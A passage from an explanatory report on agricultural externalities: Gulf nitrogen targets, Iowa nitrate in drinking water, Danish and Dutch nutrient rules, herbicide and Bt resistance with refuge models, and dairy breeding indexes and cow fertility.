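The 28% figure is flow-normalized, meaning it is based on estimates of what the river would have carried at average streamflow. This makes it a good measure of changes on the land, since a dry year would otherwise look like an improvement in farming. But algae respond to the nitrogen that actually reaches the Gulf. Prairie Rivers Network (2026), an Illinois environmental group, argues that the Midwest is getting wetter and stormier, so reaching the same goal for the Gulf will require deeper cuts than the present targets. The targets do seem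 to need recalculating if average flow is rising.

The Louisiana scientists who map the zone report in NGI's account that the river's nitrate has not fallen significantly since 2001. Nitrate is only part of total nitrogen, and the starting dates differ, so this finding conflicts less with EPA's announcement than it seems to. Stackpoole and colleagues found that total nitrogen loads fell between 1985 and 1995 and then stayed roughly level until 2017. Some of the 28% reduction therefore predates the plan EPA credits for it.

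Legacy nutrients make this even harder to judge. EPA attributes much of the rise in phosphorus to old phosphorus still leaving soils and sediments. Prairie Rivers Network objects that this implies farmers have already made the necessary cuts, when the trend is still upwards. EPA could be right about the old phosphorus, but a long and uncertain delay makes any programme hard to fault, because its defenders can always say the results are coming. It would be better to measure progress on the fields as well, where a smaller surplus should show within a year or two.

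### Nitrate in Iowa's drinking water

Central Iowa Water Works supplies about 600,000 people in and around Des Moines, mostly from rivers that drain farmland. In June 2025, nitrate in those rivers was above the drinking-water limit, and the utility banned lawn watering for the first time. Its equipment for removing nitrate could treat only so much water, so customers had to use less. The limit exists mainly to protect infants, whose blood carries less oxygen if they take in too much nitrate.

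The utility banned lawn watering again in June 2026 (Cramer, *High nitrate levels prompt a lawn watering ban for 600,000 people*, 2026). Its removal plant ran for 193 consecutive days, from January until late July, and the last restrictions ended on 27 July (NewsRadio 1040 WHO, *Central Iowa Water Works Ends Water Use Restrictions*, 2026). Smaller suppliers also had trouble. Iowa recorded 36 nitrate-related drinking-water violations in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2024 (Iowa Public Radio, *Iowa had twice the drinking water violations for nitrate in 2025*, 2026).

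Much of the nitrate in these surges may be only a year or two old. In a drought, crops take up less nitrogen and little water drains from the fields, so nitrate builds up in the soil until a wet spring flushes it out. Ballard and colleagues found that rainfall over the previous one to three years explained much of the short-term variation in the Mississippi's load. Legacy nitrogen probably raises the level from which each surge starts. Either way, the utility's customers pay to remove nitrogen that someone else spread in an earlier year.

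### Why voluntary measures have fallen short

About 93% of the nitrogen in Iowa's rivers comes from diffuse sources, mostly farmland, according to IPM Newsroom. Regulators require permits for sewage works and factories, but generally not for fields. In 2017 a federal court dismissed a suit by Des Moines's water utility, which had tried to hold upstream drainage districts responsible for nitrate. Governments instead offer farmers advice and pay part of the cost of measures such as strips of permanent plants beside streams and cover crops, which take up nitrate when the ground would otherwise be bare.

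A farmer who adopts these measures bears some of the cost and gets little of the benefit. Nobody can easily trace the nitrate in a river back to one field, so the farmer gets no credit for reducing it. If the river takes ten years to improve, the measures will seem to have failed, and *Catchment Legacies and Time Lags* warns that this discourages people from continuing with them. Illinois's 2026 report to the task force said farmers needed to adopt conservation practices faster and more widely, even though more than 110,000 people had attended its events.

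Pollution from pipes has fallen more clearly. Stackpoole and colleagues report that the river's load of ammonia, a form of nitrogen common in sewage, decreased between 1975 and 2017. Researchers attribute similar declines elsewhere to better sewage treatment. This is evidence for regulation, though pipes are also much easier to monitor and treat than fields.

Farm groups argue that the voluntary approach is working. The Iowa Farm Bureau, in *Midwest states surpass interim nitrogen reduction target for Gulf hypoxia* (2026), called the nitrogen result a significant milestone. RFD-TV's *Mississippi River Basin Surpasses Nitrogen Reduction Goals, Report Finds* quotes Courtney Briggs of the American Farm Bureau Federation as saying that the goal would never have been met without farmers' work. Iowa's agriculture secretary, Mike Naig, argues that states need flexibility because no single approach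 suits every place.

Both points have some merit. Nitrate losses fell by about 5.6 kilos per hectare a year in heavily tile-drained watersheds, where they had been high, partly because farmers used nitrogen more efficiently, according to the University of Illinois. Stackpoole and colleagues estimated that loads in recent years might have been twice as high without improvements other than changes in the surplus, such as conservation measures or the land's ability to absorb nitrogen. A uniform limit on fertilizer would greatly reduce some farmers' grain harvests while doing little for the rivers near them.

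But farmers already have a financial reason to use nitrogen efficiently, and better maize hybrids help them do so. Less nitrogen is also falling from the air. So it isn't clear that voluntary programmes caused most of the decline, and they have not brought the Gulf near its goal or kept Des Moines's rivers within the drinking-water limit. The need for flexibility is a better argument against uniform rules than against binding ones, since a regulator could set a limit on nitrogen losses and let each farmer decide how to meet it.

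### Danish quotas and Dutch nutrient accounts

Denmark and the Netherlands both made farmers account for their nitrogen. Denmark limited how much a farm could apply, while the Netherlands charged farms for the surplus.

Denmark set out in 1987 to halve its nitrogen losses to water. It required farmers to keep fertilizer accounts, and from 1998 it set their quotas 10% below the most profitable dose. The quota counted a fixed share of the nitrogen in manure, so a farmer who wasted manure could not buy more fertilizer to replace it. In 2003 an official evaluation estimated that leaching from farmland had fallen by almost half since the 1980s, and that much of the drop came from better use of manure.

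On the illustrative maize field above, a 10% cut would reduce fertilizer by 18 kilos. If the grain then contained 8 kilos less nitrogen, the surplus would fall by 10 kilos, from 60 to 50. Less nitrogen in the grain can mean less protein, even where the weight of the harvest hardly changes. Danish wheat did lose protein, and farmers complained that they had to buy more protein feed for their pigs. Wheat yields also stopped growing, but the same happened in several neighbouring countries without such quotas, so the quotas were probably not the only cause.

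The quotas became stricter without anyone deciding to tighten them, because the government held down the national total while the most profitable dose rose. By 2015 farmers were limited to nearly 20% less than that dose. They had a fair complaint, since the cut applied equally to fields that leaked a lot of nitrogen into sensitive waters and fields that leaked very little. That year a new government agreed to raise the quotas back to the most profitable level and promised to control losses with measures aimed at vulnerable areas, such as more cover crops.

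The Dutch scheme, called MINAS, began in 1998. Farmers recorded the nitrogen and phosphate that entered the farm in feed and fertilizer and what left in milk, meat, crops and manure. They paid a charge on any surplus above an allowance. If the allowance were 40 kilos per hectare and the charge €2 a kilo, the farmer in the example would owe €40, and could avoid it by spreading less fertilizer or getting more of it into the grain. The scheme worked much like a stock price, since it charged farmers for adding to the store of nitrogen and let them choose how to add less.

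Dairy farmers reduced their surpluses considerably, largely by buying less fertilizer. Pig and poultry farmers found it harder, because they had little land and had to pay others to take their manure. Their accounts depended on how much nitrogen and phosphate the manure contained, which was hard to measure accurately from samples. Some disputed charges they blamed on sampling errors, and any farmer could reduce the surplus on paper by overstating the nutrients in the manure that left the farm. A fertilizer quota is easier to check, because inspectors can compare a farm's accounts with suppliers' sales.

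The European Union's Nitrates Directive requires governments to limit what farmers apply to the land, with a standard maximum of 170 kilos of nitrogen per hectare a year from manure. In October 2003 the European Court of Justice ruled that MINAS's charges for surpluses did not meet this requirement, so in 2006 the Netherlands replaced them with limits on application.

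## Herbicide-tolerant and Bt crops: resistance with and without mandatory refuges

Danish and Dutch officials began to regulate nitrogen after farms had been losing it to water for decades. When American farmers took up genetically engineered crops, regulators tried to act before the damage occurred, but only for one of the two main kinds.

Herbicide-tolerant and Bt crops both went on sale in 1996, often to the same farmers. Herbicide-tolerant crops, starting with Monsanto's Roundup Ready soybeans, survive glyphosate, a weedkiller that kills most other plants. Bt crops carry a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and make a protein that kills certain caterpillars or beetles when they eat the plant. Weeds can evolve resistance to glyphosate, and insects to the Bt protein. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required growers of Bt crops to plant a refuge, an area of the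 same crop without the toxin. It has not required anything similar for other methods of pest control, according to slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2019).

### Why nobody saves susceptibility

Resistance to a poison spreads in much the same way that Indonesia's planthoppers overcame resistant rice. The few insects or weeds that already carry a resistance gene survive, and their descendants make up a growing share of each generation.

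Carrière, Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Governing evolution*, treat pests' susceptibility as a common-pool resource that can be depleted, like a shared aquifer. Suppose 100 farmers share one population of moths. A refuge costs the farmer who plants it $1,000 a year in lost harvest, and it keeps the toxin effective for longer, which is worth $3,000 spread equally over all 100 farms. The farmer who planted it gets back $30. If all 100 plant refuges, each loses $1,000 and gains $3,000, but any one of them would do better still by not planting while the other 99 do.

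### A one-gene example

Suppose resistance in a moth depends on one gene with two versions, r for resistant and s for susceptible, and every moth has two copies of the gene. Resistance is recessive if only moths with two r copies survive on Bt plants. If moths mate at random and r makes up a share q of all copies of the gene, a share q² of their young have two r copies. When q is 0.1%, that is one caterpillar in a million.

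Now suppose a fraction f of the caterpillars grow up in a refuge, where they all survive. In the next generation the share of r is

q[f + (1 − f)q] / [f + (1 − f)q²]

With a refuge of 20%, this gives:

| Generation | Share of r copies | Resistant caterpillars |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 228 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 253 | 10% | 1 in 100 |
| 258 | 70% | 1 in 2 |

A laboratory that tested 1,000 caterpillars in generation 228 would probably find no resistant ones. A farmer might notice nothing in generation 253, but five generations later half the caterpillars would survive the toxin.

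The refuge slows this down because the rare moth with two r copies almost always mates with one of the many susceptible moths from the refuge. Their young have one r copy each and die on Bt plants. Without a refuge, only moths with two r copies would survive, so the next generation would be fully resistant.

The refuge works much less well if one r copy gives some protection:

| Refuge | One-copy insects that survive on Bt plants | Share of r at the start | Generations until r exceeds half |
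|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 0.1% | 258 |
| 5% | None | 0.1% | 59 |
| 20% | Half | 0.1% | 7 |
| 20% | Half | 10% | 3 |
| 50% | Half | 10% | 6 |

Breeders therefore try to make Bt plants so poisonous that one r copy does not help an insect survive. The usual standard for this "high dose" is 25 times the amount needed to kill susceptible insects. The example leaves out fitness costs, the handicaps that resistance genes often impose where there is no toxin. Carrière and Tabashnik (2023), in *Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance*, found that such costs are associated with slower evolution of resistance in the field.

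### Glyphosate: why resistance seemed unlikely

Farmers had used the weedkiller glyphosate since the 1970s with hardly any sign of resistance. *Perspectives on Glyphosate Resistance* (Bradshaw, Padgette and colleagues, 1997) argued that this would probably continue. All four authors worked for Monsanto, which made glyphosate. Glyphosate blocks an enzyme that plants need, and they expected that a weed with an altered enzyme might survive glyphosate but would survive less well in other ways. They also noted that laboratories had tried hard to select resistant plants, with limited success, and that engineering the tolerant crops had taken complex manipulations that seemed unlikely to happen in nature.

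The reasoning was respectable, but it was based on a long record of glyphosate being used differently. Before 1996, spraying glyphosate over most growing crops would kill them, so farmers also relied on other weedkillers and ploughing. With Roundup Ready seed they could spray the whole field in mid-season, and many gave up other methods of weed control. This selected heavily for resistant weeds, and the earlier record was poor evidence of how weeds would respond.

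There was also contrary evidence at the time. Researchers reported resistant ryegrass in an Australian orchard in 1996, according to Iowa State University Extension's *Status and concerns for glyphosate resistance*. Bradshaw and colleagues wrote that there were no verified cases in the field, although their reference list includes a 1996 paper on resistant ryegrass. In March 1997, Green Left's *Weeds could develop resistance to Roundup* reported that the plant scientist Jonathan Gressel had argued in another review that weeds faced fewer obstacles to resistance than people assumed.

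Weeds needed less resistance to survive glyphosate than crop engineers had wanted for their crops. *Evolved glyphosate resistance in plants* (Powles and Preston, 2006) described weeds from Malaysia, Australia and Chile in which a change to a single amino acid made the enzyme that glyphosate targets weakly resistant, which was enough for the herbicide to fail commercially.

### The spread of resistant weeds

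Horseweed was the first weed to become resistant in Roundup Ready soybeans, with resistant plants found in Delaware within about five years of the crop's launch. Palmer amaranth, a fast-growing pigweed, did more damage as it spread through the cotton and soybean fields of the South and into the Midwest. One plant can produce hundreds of thousands of seeds, and the wind carries its pollen, so even a careful farmer can get resistant weeds from neighboring farms. Many resistant Palmer amaranth plants have dozens of extra copies of the gene for the unmutated enzyme that glyphosate targets, and make more of the enzyme than a normal dose can block.

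Powles and Preston reported at least eight glyphosate-resistant weed species in 2006. *Global perspective of herbicide-resistant weeds* (2014) reported 24, and CropLife's *Restocking the Herbicides Toolbox* now puts the number in the dozens. In a survey from the early 2010s reported by AgriBusiness Global, American farmers said they had glyphosate-resistant weeds on 61.2 million acres (25 million hectares), almost double the area in 2010. The International Herbicide-Resistant Weed Database (2026) listed 273 species resistant to at least one herbicide in February 2026, up from 220 in 2014.

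These counts show how many species have become resistant somewhere, but not how well glyphosate still works. To measure its effectiveness, Landau, Hager and Williams at the University of Illinois collected nearly 8 million observations from herbicide trials between 1996 and 2021, with help from 24 institutions. AgriNews (2024) reports that they kept the trials that had tested glyphosate every year, alone or after another herbicide, and looked at seven major weeds. Glyphosate's control of all seven had declined, according to Laboratory Equipment's *Study*. The trials were originally run to compare products, so the evidence of decline was a by-product.

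Seed companies responded with crops that also tolerate dicamba or 2,4-D, two older weedkillers. In 2015 Monsanto and Dow AgroSciences described their new herbicide combinations as highly effective, but a Kansas State University scientist warned that the combinations still had difficulty controlling weeds in the university's tests (Genetic Literacy Project, *Scientists and policymakers concerns mount as weed resistance to glyphosate increases*, 2015). Dicamba can evaporate after spraying and drift onto a neighbour's land, where it injures soybeans and other plants without the tolerance gene. The neighbour then has a reason to buy tolerant seed just to protect the crop, which leads to more spraying. CropLife reports that some weeds now resist dicamba, and that waterhemp, another pigweed, has become resistant to glufosinate, another alternative herbicide.

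### The refuge rules for Bt crops

EPA considers insects' susceptibility to Bt a public good, partly because Bt crops let farmers spray fewer harmful insecticides. EPA's *Insect Resistance Management for Bt Plant-Incorporated Protectants* sets out these refuge sizes for Bt maize:

| Target pest and number of toxins | Corn Belt | Cotton-growing regions |
|---|---|---|
| Caterpillars, one toxin | 20% | 50% |
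| Caterpillars, two or more toxins | 5% | 20% |
| Rootworm, one toxin | 20% | 20% |
| Rootworm, two or more toxins | 5% | 5% |

Refuges are larger in cotton regions because one important caterpillar feeds on both maize and cotton and may be exposed to the same toxin in each. A combination of toxins, called a pyramid, allows a smaller refuge because an insect that resists one toxin usually dies from the other. For some products, companies mix the refuge seed into the bag so that the farmer can't leave it out. But caterpillars can then crawl between Bt and ordinary plants, which may speed the evolution of resistance.

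EPA relies on the companies that sell Bt seed to police farmers. The companies must put the refuge requirement in their contracts, survey growers and visit farms. They send a warning letter after a first violation and may refuse to sell to a farmer after a second. Carrière and colleagues point out that a farmer refused by one company can still buy from a competitor. The companies must also test insects every year for signs of resistance and investigate unexpected damage.

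### Which insects stayed susceptible

In 1997, researchers' models suggested that insects might overcome Bt crops in as few as three years. The outcome was better but very uneven. *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops* (Tabashnik et al., 2023) reviewed 73 cases, each covering one pest species' response to one toxin in one country. In 30 cases, the insects were as susceptible as ever. In 17, they had become less susceptible but the crop still worked. In the other 26, resistance had made the crop less effective, which the paper calls practical resistance. There had been only three such cases in 2005, and *Rootworm resistance to Bt associated with increased injury to corn pyramids* (Tabashnik and Carriere, 2025) puts the latest count at 31 or more.

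In the 16 Bt crop failures known by 2016, pests evolved resistance in just over five years on average, according to the Genetic Literacy Project (2017). Glyphosate had no refuge rule, yet it lasted about two decades before its first confirmed failure.

The pink bollworm, a caterpillar that eats little except cotton, provides the best evidence that refuges matter. *Global Patterns of Resistance to Bt Crops Highlighting Pink Bollworm* (Tabashnik and Carrière, 2019) compares the insect's history in the three largest cotton producers.

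India's government required refuges but did not check whether farmers planted them. Companies supplied the refuge seed in a separate bag, but most of the country's more than 7 million Bt cotton growers didn't plant it. Sellers of unapproved seed supplied no refuge seed. The bollworm became resistant to the toxin in the first Bt cotton by 2009, and later to the two-toxin cotton that followed.

China had no refuge rule, and resistance began to rise there too. Then, to save money, farmers started buying second-generation seed from Bt hybrids. A quarter of the plants grown from this seed lack the Bt gene, because each hybrid parent has only one copy to pass on. These plants served as accidental refuges, and resistance fell.

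American growers planted refuges for the first ten years, and the bollworm stayed susceptible even in Arizona, where resistance was favoured because more than half the cotton was Bt cotton and the insect breeds five times a year. From 2006 the state replaced refuges with sterile moths as the source of susceptible mates, releasing 11.4 billion by 2014. The US declared the pest eradicated in 2018. Cotton growers' use of insecticide fell by 82%, according to *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Bt Crops* (Tabashnik, 2025). The first ten years support the use of refuges, but the later success is little evidence for or against them because sterile moths had taken their place.

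Australia's cotton industry had a harder problem, because its first Bt cotton did not deliver a high dose against its two main caterpillars. From 1996 to 2003 it kept a 70% refuge, while American growers could plant as little as 4%. Australian caterpillars remained susceptible, but a related American species, the cotton bollworm, was resistant by 2002. Besides its larger refuges, Australia had no Bt maize to expose the insects to similar toxins, and it replaced one-toxin cotton with two-toxin cotton in a single year. American farmers grew both types for eight years, which gave insects a chance to evolve resistance to the toxins one at a time.

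### Western corn rootworm

The western corn rootworm is a beetle whose larvae eat maize roots. Companies introduced Bt maize against it in 2003, with a 20% refuge. In 2009 farmers in Iowa found badly damaged roots on the new maize. For *Field-Evolved Resistance to Bt Maize by Western Corn Rootworm* (2011), Gassmann, Petzold-Maxwell and colleagues collected insects from these fields and raised their young on Bt maize in the laboratory. More of these young survived than the young of insects from undamaged fields. Every damaged field had grown maize with the same toxin for at least three years running.

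The technology still looked sound around 2010, when an entomologist at the University of Illinois remarked that perhaps people should be surprised that resistance had not yet occurred after 15 growing seasons of Bt maize.

Gassmann (2021), in *Resistance to Bt Maize by Western Corn Rootworm*, explains why the refuge was poorly suited to this insect. None of the toxins reaches a high dose, so some larvae with one copy of a resistance gene survive. Most adults move only about 40 metres a day and often mate near the plant where they emerged, so few beetles from a separate refuge reach the resistant ones. Resistance copies were also already common, at an estimated 5 to 20% of all copies of the gene. If half of the insects with one resistance copy survive, the example above predicts that resistance copies will be in the majority after two to four generations. Rootworms breed once a year, so six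 years was longer than predicted, perhaps because farmers took several years to adopt the seed.

Compliance with the refuge rule also fell. *Complacency on the Farm* (Jaffe, 2009), a report for a consumer-advocacy group, used seed companies' survey data. The share of growers of rootworm maize who planted a large enough refuge fell from 89% in 2006 to 74% in 2008, and the share who planted it close enough fell from 82% to 63%. Some of the drop may not be real, because the companies switched from telephone to internet surveys during that period and only 103 growers answered the last one. But the companies' farm visits also found a decline, from 95% to 85%. *How to Save Bt* (DTN/Progressive Farmer, 2020) reports that industry surveys between 2011 and 2016 found that 11 to 46% of maize growers had not planted a required refuge.

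Poor compliance probably made resistance spread faster, but it can't be the main reason for the first failures, because the recorded decline in compliance began only about three rootworm generations before 2009.

Newer products did not solve the problem for long. Rootworms that resisted the first toxin also resisted two similar ones. A fourth toxin worked differently, but companies often combined it with one that was already failing, so in many fields it was the only toxin in the plant that still worked. By 2017 two Iowa populations resisted all four. In March 2026 the US Department of Agriculture cleared a new Bayer maize that combines two insecticidal proteins with an RNA component (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *USDA Deregulates Corn Engineered for Insect Resistance*). The RNA kills rootworms differently from Bt toxins, but Tabashnik and Carriere have already found that maize combining RNA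 with Bt suffers more damage where rootworms resist the Bt toxins.

EPA also changed how companies look for resistance. Companies used to test rootworms from a few random places each year. Under EPA's *Framework to Delay Corn Rootworm Resistance*, they instead investigate fields with unexpected damage and take action within half a mile of any confirmed case. This makes sense because rootworms move so little that a few random samples could easily miss a resistant field. But by the time damage appears, most of the local rootworms may be resistant, and a field loses 15 to 17% of its yield for each ring of roots that the larvae destroy.

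### More Bt maize than farmers needed

Many farmers paid for rootworm protection that they didn't need. Purdue University's *Midwestern field trials suggest overuse of rootworm-resistant corn reduces farmers’ profits* (2025) describes an analysis of 12 years of field trials from ten Corn Belt states. Between 2014 and 2016, rootworm damage reduced maize yields by about 3 tonnes per hectare in the western states but only about 0.5 in the eastern ones, where farmers rotate crops more. Farmers in both regions planted rootworm Bt maize at similar rates. The overuse cost them an estimated $1.6 billion, according to Beckwith in *Consequences of overplanting rootworm-resistant maize in the US Corn Belt*.

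These farmers were also hurting their own profits, which complicates the story of the shared stock. One reason is that companies put their best genetics into seed that bundles several toxins, so a farmer who wants the highest yield has to buy the toxins too. In NC State University's *How social science helps keep bugs off corn* (2026), the entomologist Dominic Reisig blames poor refuge planting on a shortage of high-yielding seed without Bt, weak enforcement, and seed companies' lack of incentive to sell refuge seed. He supports an EPA proposal to make farmers buy refuge seed with Bt seed, but thinks it still puts too much responsibility on farmers. Some farmers have opposed stricter rules. One Illinois grower told EPA that more refuge seed in the bag would only lower farmers' revenue, according to Agri-Pulse's *Objections raised to EPA proposal to protect use of Bt traits*.

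### Rules or biology?

The tallies of resistant species can't show whether refuge rules are the reason many insects stayed susceptible to Bt while dozens of weeds became resistant to glyphosate. The Bt reviews include cases in which researchers looked for resistance and found none, but the weed database lists only resistant weeds.

Comparisons within Bt crops are more useful. The European corn borer, a caterpillar, and the rootworm lived in the same maize under the same 20% refuge rule, and growers' compliance was similar. The borer showed no resistance in the Corn Belt for at least 15 years, while the rootworm became resistant in six. Biology explains most of that gap, since Bt maize gives the borer a high dose of toxin and the borer's moths fly much farther than rootworm beetles. A stricter rule would have helped only somewhat. In the one-gene example, raising the rootworm refuge from 20%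 to 50% delays resistance from three generations to six.

The pink bollworm and the first toxin were the same in all three countries, so differences in refuges most likely explain the different outcomes. The outcomes depended on whether farmers actually planted refuges. India had few refuges despite requiring them, and China had refuges without a requirement. Even so, mandatory rules with inspections seem to achieve more than voluntary guidelines. In Brazil, where refuges were voluntary, as few as 20% of farmers may have followed the advice, and the fall armyworm became resistant.

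Refuges would probably have done little to slow resistance to glyphosate. According to *Herbicide-resistant weeds*, resistance in most resistant weeds comes from a single gene with a high degree of dominance, so crossing with susceptible plants would not remove it. An unsprayed strip would also fill the soil with weed seed. A useful rule would have had to limit how often farmers relied on glyphosate alone, for example by requiring them to rotate crops and use other herbicides. That would have cost them money each year to prevent a problem that the manufacturer's scientists thought unlikely. Regulators could at least have required Monsanto to test weeds for resistance every year, as they required Bt companies to test insects.

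## Dairy cattle: selection for milk and the repair of the breeding index

Dairy breeders eventually corrected their own yield target, partly because a farmer whose cows struggle to conceive bears most of the cost, whereas a farmer who plants a Bt refuge pays for it and shares the benefit with the neighbours. From the 1960s, American breeders chose bulls mainly by how much milk their daughters produced each year. Yields rose steeply and fertility fell. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) began ranking bulls on health as well as milk in 1994, and added fertility in 2003. Fertility has since partly recovered.

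### How selecting for milk lowers fertility

Many of the genes that raise milk yield also make cows slower to conceive, so selecting for milk changes fertility too. Geneticists call this a correlated response. Its size depends partly on heritability, the share of the variation among animals that comes from genetic differences they pass on to their young. It also depends on the genetic correlation, which measures from −1 to +1 how far the same genes affect both traits. Walsh (2021), in *Selection on Multiple Traits*, derives the change after one generation:

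correlated response = i × h₁ × h₂ × r × σ

Here i is the selection intensity, or how many standard deviations above average the chosen parents are for milk. The terms h₁ and h₂ are the square roots of the heritabilities of milk and fertility, r is the genetic correlation between them, and σ is the standard deviation of fertility among cows, including variation from all causes.

A common measure of fertility is days open, the number of days from calving to the next conception. VanRaden, Sanders and colleagues (2004), in *Development of a National Genetic Evaluation for Cow Fertility*, used records from over a million Holsteins, the main American dairy breed. They estimated a heritability of 0.264 for milk and 0.037 for days open, and a genetic correlation of 0.38. In a second set of records, a nearly identical measure of fertility had a standard deviation of 75 days. With a selection intensity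 of 1, days open increase by

1 × √0.264 × √0.037 × 0.38 × 75 ≈ 2.8 days per generation.

If the standard deviation of milk yield is 1,300 kilos, the same selection adds 0.264 × 1,300, or about 340 kilos of milk. Each extra 1,000 kilos therefore comes with about eight more days open.

A farmer would hardly notice an increase of 2.8 days, because chance alone moves the average of a 100-cow herd by about 7.5 days (75 ÷ √100). But undoing the increase would take a full generation of equally strong selection for fewer days open, ignoring milk, since that would shorten them by only about 2.8 days (0.037 × 75). Selection on one trait can thus damage another trait whose low heritability makes it hard to improve directly.

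### How much of the decline was genetic

*Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that the yearly milk yield of US Holsteins rose by 79% between 1964 and 2004, from 6,309 to 11,324 kilos, and that the time cows needed to conceive rose by about 30 days. The example above would predict about 40 days if the whole rise in milk were genetic, which is roughly the size of the observed increase.

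The best evidence that selection caused the decline in fertility comes from the University of Minnesota, which has kept an unselected line of Holsteins alongside a line selected for milk since 1964. Milk yield and fertility stayed the same in the unselected line, while the selected line followed the national trends. Both lines were managed in the same way, so management can't explain the difference. Ma and colleagues conclude that selection also produced most of the rise in milk yield, although better feeding may have helped high-yielding cows more than the others.

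On ordinary farms the genetic share of the fertility decline is less certain. VanRaden and colleagues put it at about 40% in 2004. Norman, Walton and Dürr (2016), in *Reproductive status of cows in Dairy Herd Improvement programs*, report that days open rose by 37 between 1960 and 2000, and attribute about 75% of the increase to genetics. Genetic and other causes are hard to separate, partly because of how farmers manage their cows. VanRaden, Sanders and colleagues (2002) noted in *Daughter pregnancy rate evaluation of cow fertility* that farmers may deliberately wait longer before inseminating their best milkers. That delay can look like a genetic link between high milk yield and poor fertility.

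### Why breeders were slow to select for fertility

USDA's calving records went back to 1960, but it did not rate bulls on fertility until February 2003, when at least 13 other countries already did. It had held back because heritability was so low. A bull's rating rests largely on his daughters' records, and a standard formula gives its reliability as

n ÷ [n + (4 − h²) ÷ h²]

for n daughters and heritability h². To reach 80% reliability takes about 57 daughters for milk and 430 for days open.

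In 1986 the geneticist A. E. Freeman warned that successful selection for milk might reduce fertility so much that breeders would have to select for fertility too. He also asked whether new reproductive techniques might make that unnecessary. Farmers got such techniques, including hormone treatments that bring cows into heat at the same time, but fertility kept falling.

Breeders also favoured thin, angular cows, which look productive and score well with judges but conceive less readily. *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions* suggests that selecting for this look probably contributed directly to the decline.

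### Putting a price on each trait

In 1943, L. N. Hazel set out the genetic basis for ranking animals on several traits at once. In a selection index of this kind, each trait has an economic weight, which is the extra profit from one more unit of that trait when the others stay the same. A bull's score is the sum of these weights, each multiplied by his expected effect on that trait in his daughters.

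For example, the current weights in USDA's net merit index are $5.01 for a pound of milk fat, $30 for a month of productive life (time in the milking herd), and $6 for a point of daughter pregnancy rate. Daughter pregnancy rate is the percentage of non-pregnant cows that conceive in each 21-day cycle, and a one-point increase means about four fewer days between calving and conception. Suppose bull A's daughters give 20 pounds more fat than bull B's, but B's daughters stay in the herd three months longer and have a pregnancy rate three points higher. A's advantage is worth $100 and B's is worth $108, so B ranks higher.

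The weight on fertility works like a price on using up a stock, because it lowers a bull's score for the fertility his daughters will lose. USDA (2025) starts from a loss of $0.75 for each extra day open, then adjusts for the number of lactations, the value of extra calves and the overlap with other traits. The $6 weight understates the total value of fertility because infertile cows leave the herd early, and the index counts that loss under productive life.

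USDA's first economic index, in 1971, covered only milk and fat. Its history of the weights shows how far the index has moved since then:

| Share of total weight | 1971 | 1994 | 2003 | 2010 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk, fat and protein | 100% | 74% | 55% | 35% | 39% |
| Productive life | – | 20% | 11% | 22% | 12% |
| Udder health | – | 6% | 9% | 10% | 3% |
| Daughter pregnancy rate | – | – | 7% | 11% | 3% |
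| Other traits | – | – | 18% | 22% | 43% |

Selection for productive life may have protected fertility before USDA rated fertility itself, because cows that conceive easily tend to stay in the herd. The genetic trend in Holstein fertility became nearly flat after 1994. But VanRaden (2004) observes in *Selection on Net Merit to Improve Lifetime Profit* that many breeders were slow to use the new traits, and genetic merit for pregnancy rate still fell by one point over the 1990s as a whole. He expected selection on the 2003 index to raise it by one point over the next decade, with slightly less progress in yield.

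He also estimated that the 2003 revision would speed up progress in profit by only 2%, a gain worth $5 million a year. At USDA's current prices, the extra 5,000 kilos of milk a cow gave by 2004 would bring in about $1,200 a year after feed, while 30 more days open would cost about $22, plus extra inseminations and earlier culling. Selecting for milk alone was a mistake, but it still left farmers far better off than not selecting at all.

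### How much the index helped fertility recover

Norman and colleagues report that the average time between a Holstein's calvings peaked at 423 days in 2005 and 2006 and fell to 403 by 2013. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding (CDCB), which took over the rating of US bulls from USDA in 2013, later reported an average of 397 days. It also reported that farmers needed 2.0 inseminations per conception in 2020, down from 2.5 in 2010.

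The 2003 index can't explain the start of this recovery. A heifer conceived that autumn would have had her first calf in about 2006, and these heifers were only a small part of the national herd at first. Meanwhile, more farmers used hormone treatments to inseminate cows at a set time. In the ten years from 2004, the time from calving to the first insemination fell by 10 days and the time to the last one by 19, so about half of the improvement came from starting insemination earlier.

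Genes made a difference to fertility. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* describes a study in which first-time mothers in the best quarter for genetic fertility conceived 30 days sooner than those in the worst quarter, even though all cows in each herd were managed alike. But it notes that actual fertility has risen more than genetic fertility since 2000, which suggests that management accounts for much of the improvement. According to *Genome-Wide Association Study of Daughter Pregnancy Rate in Crossbred Dairy Cows*, Holsteins have not fully regained the fertility they have lost since the 1960s.

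### The Nordic countries started earlier

Sweden's national index already covered 12 traits in 1975, and before 1994 only Scandinavian countries included health traits in their indexes. In 2004, fat and protein together made up 25% of the weight in Sweden's index and 55% in the American one.

*Level-biases in estimated breeding values* reports that breeders of the Norwegian Red, Norway's main dairy breed, added fertility to their goals in the early 1970s and health later that decade. Health and fertility now make up a third of the breeding goal. Between 1985 and 2005, while dairy cows' fertility fell in much of the world, the Norwegian Red's calving interval and the share of cows culled for infertility stayed fairly constant. Breed and farming methods also differ between countries, so the index may not be the only reason. But the result fits the Minnesota experiment, where cows not selected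 for milk kept their fertility.

Norway had unusually good records. *Growth rate, health and welfare in a dairy herd with natural suckling* reports that the country has registered every veterinary treatment of every cow since 1975, and that 96.5% of its cows were in the national recording system by 2003. The breeding company pays technicians and vets for an insemination only once they register it, which *Reproductive performance of Norwegian cattle from 1985 to 2005* gives as one reason to trust the fertility data.

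### Keeping the index up to date

USDA has revised net merit nine times since 1994. CDCB's board approved the latest revision in December 2024, and it took effect the following April, as CDCB's *National dairy genetic index update base change set for April 2025* had announced. The revision gives more weight to fat and less to protein, because their prices had changed, and penalizes large cows more for the feed they eat. It ranks young Holstein bulls almost exactly as the 2021 version did, with a correlation of 0.992. Breeders probably accept small, regular changes more easily than one large change, since few bulls lose much of their value at once.

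The index is not designed to maximize cows' fertility. USDA expected ten years of selection on the 2025 version to lower daughter pregnancy rate by only 0.2 points and to raise cows' and heifers' conception rates per insemination by more than two points.

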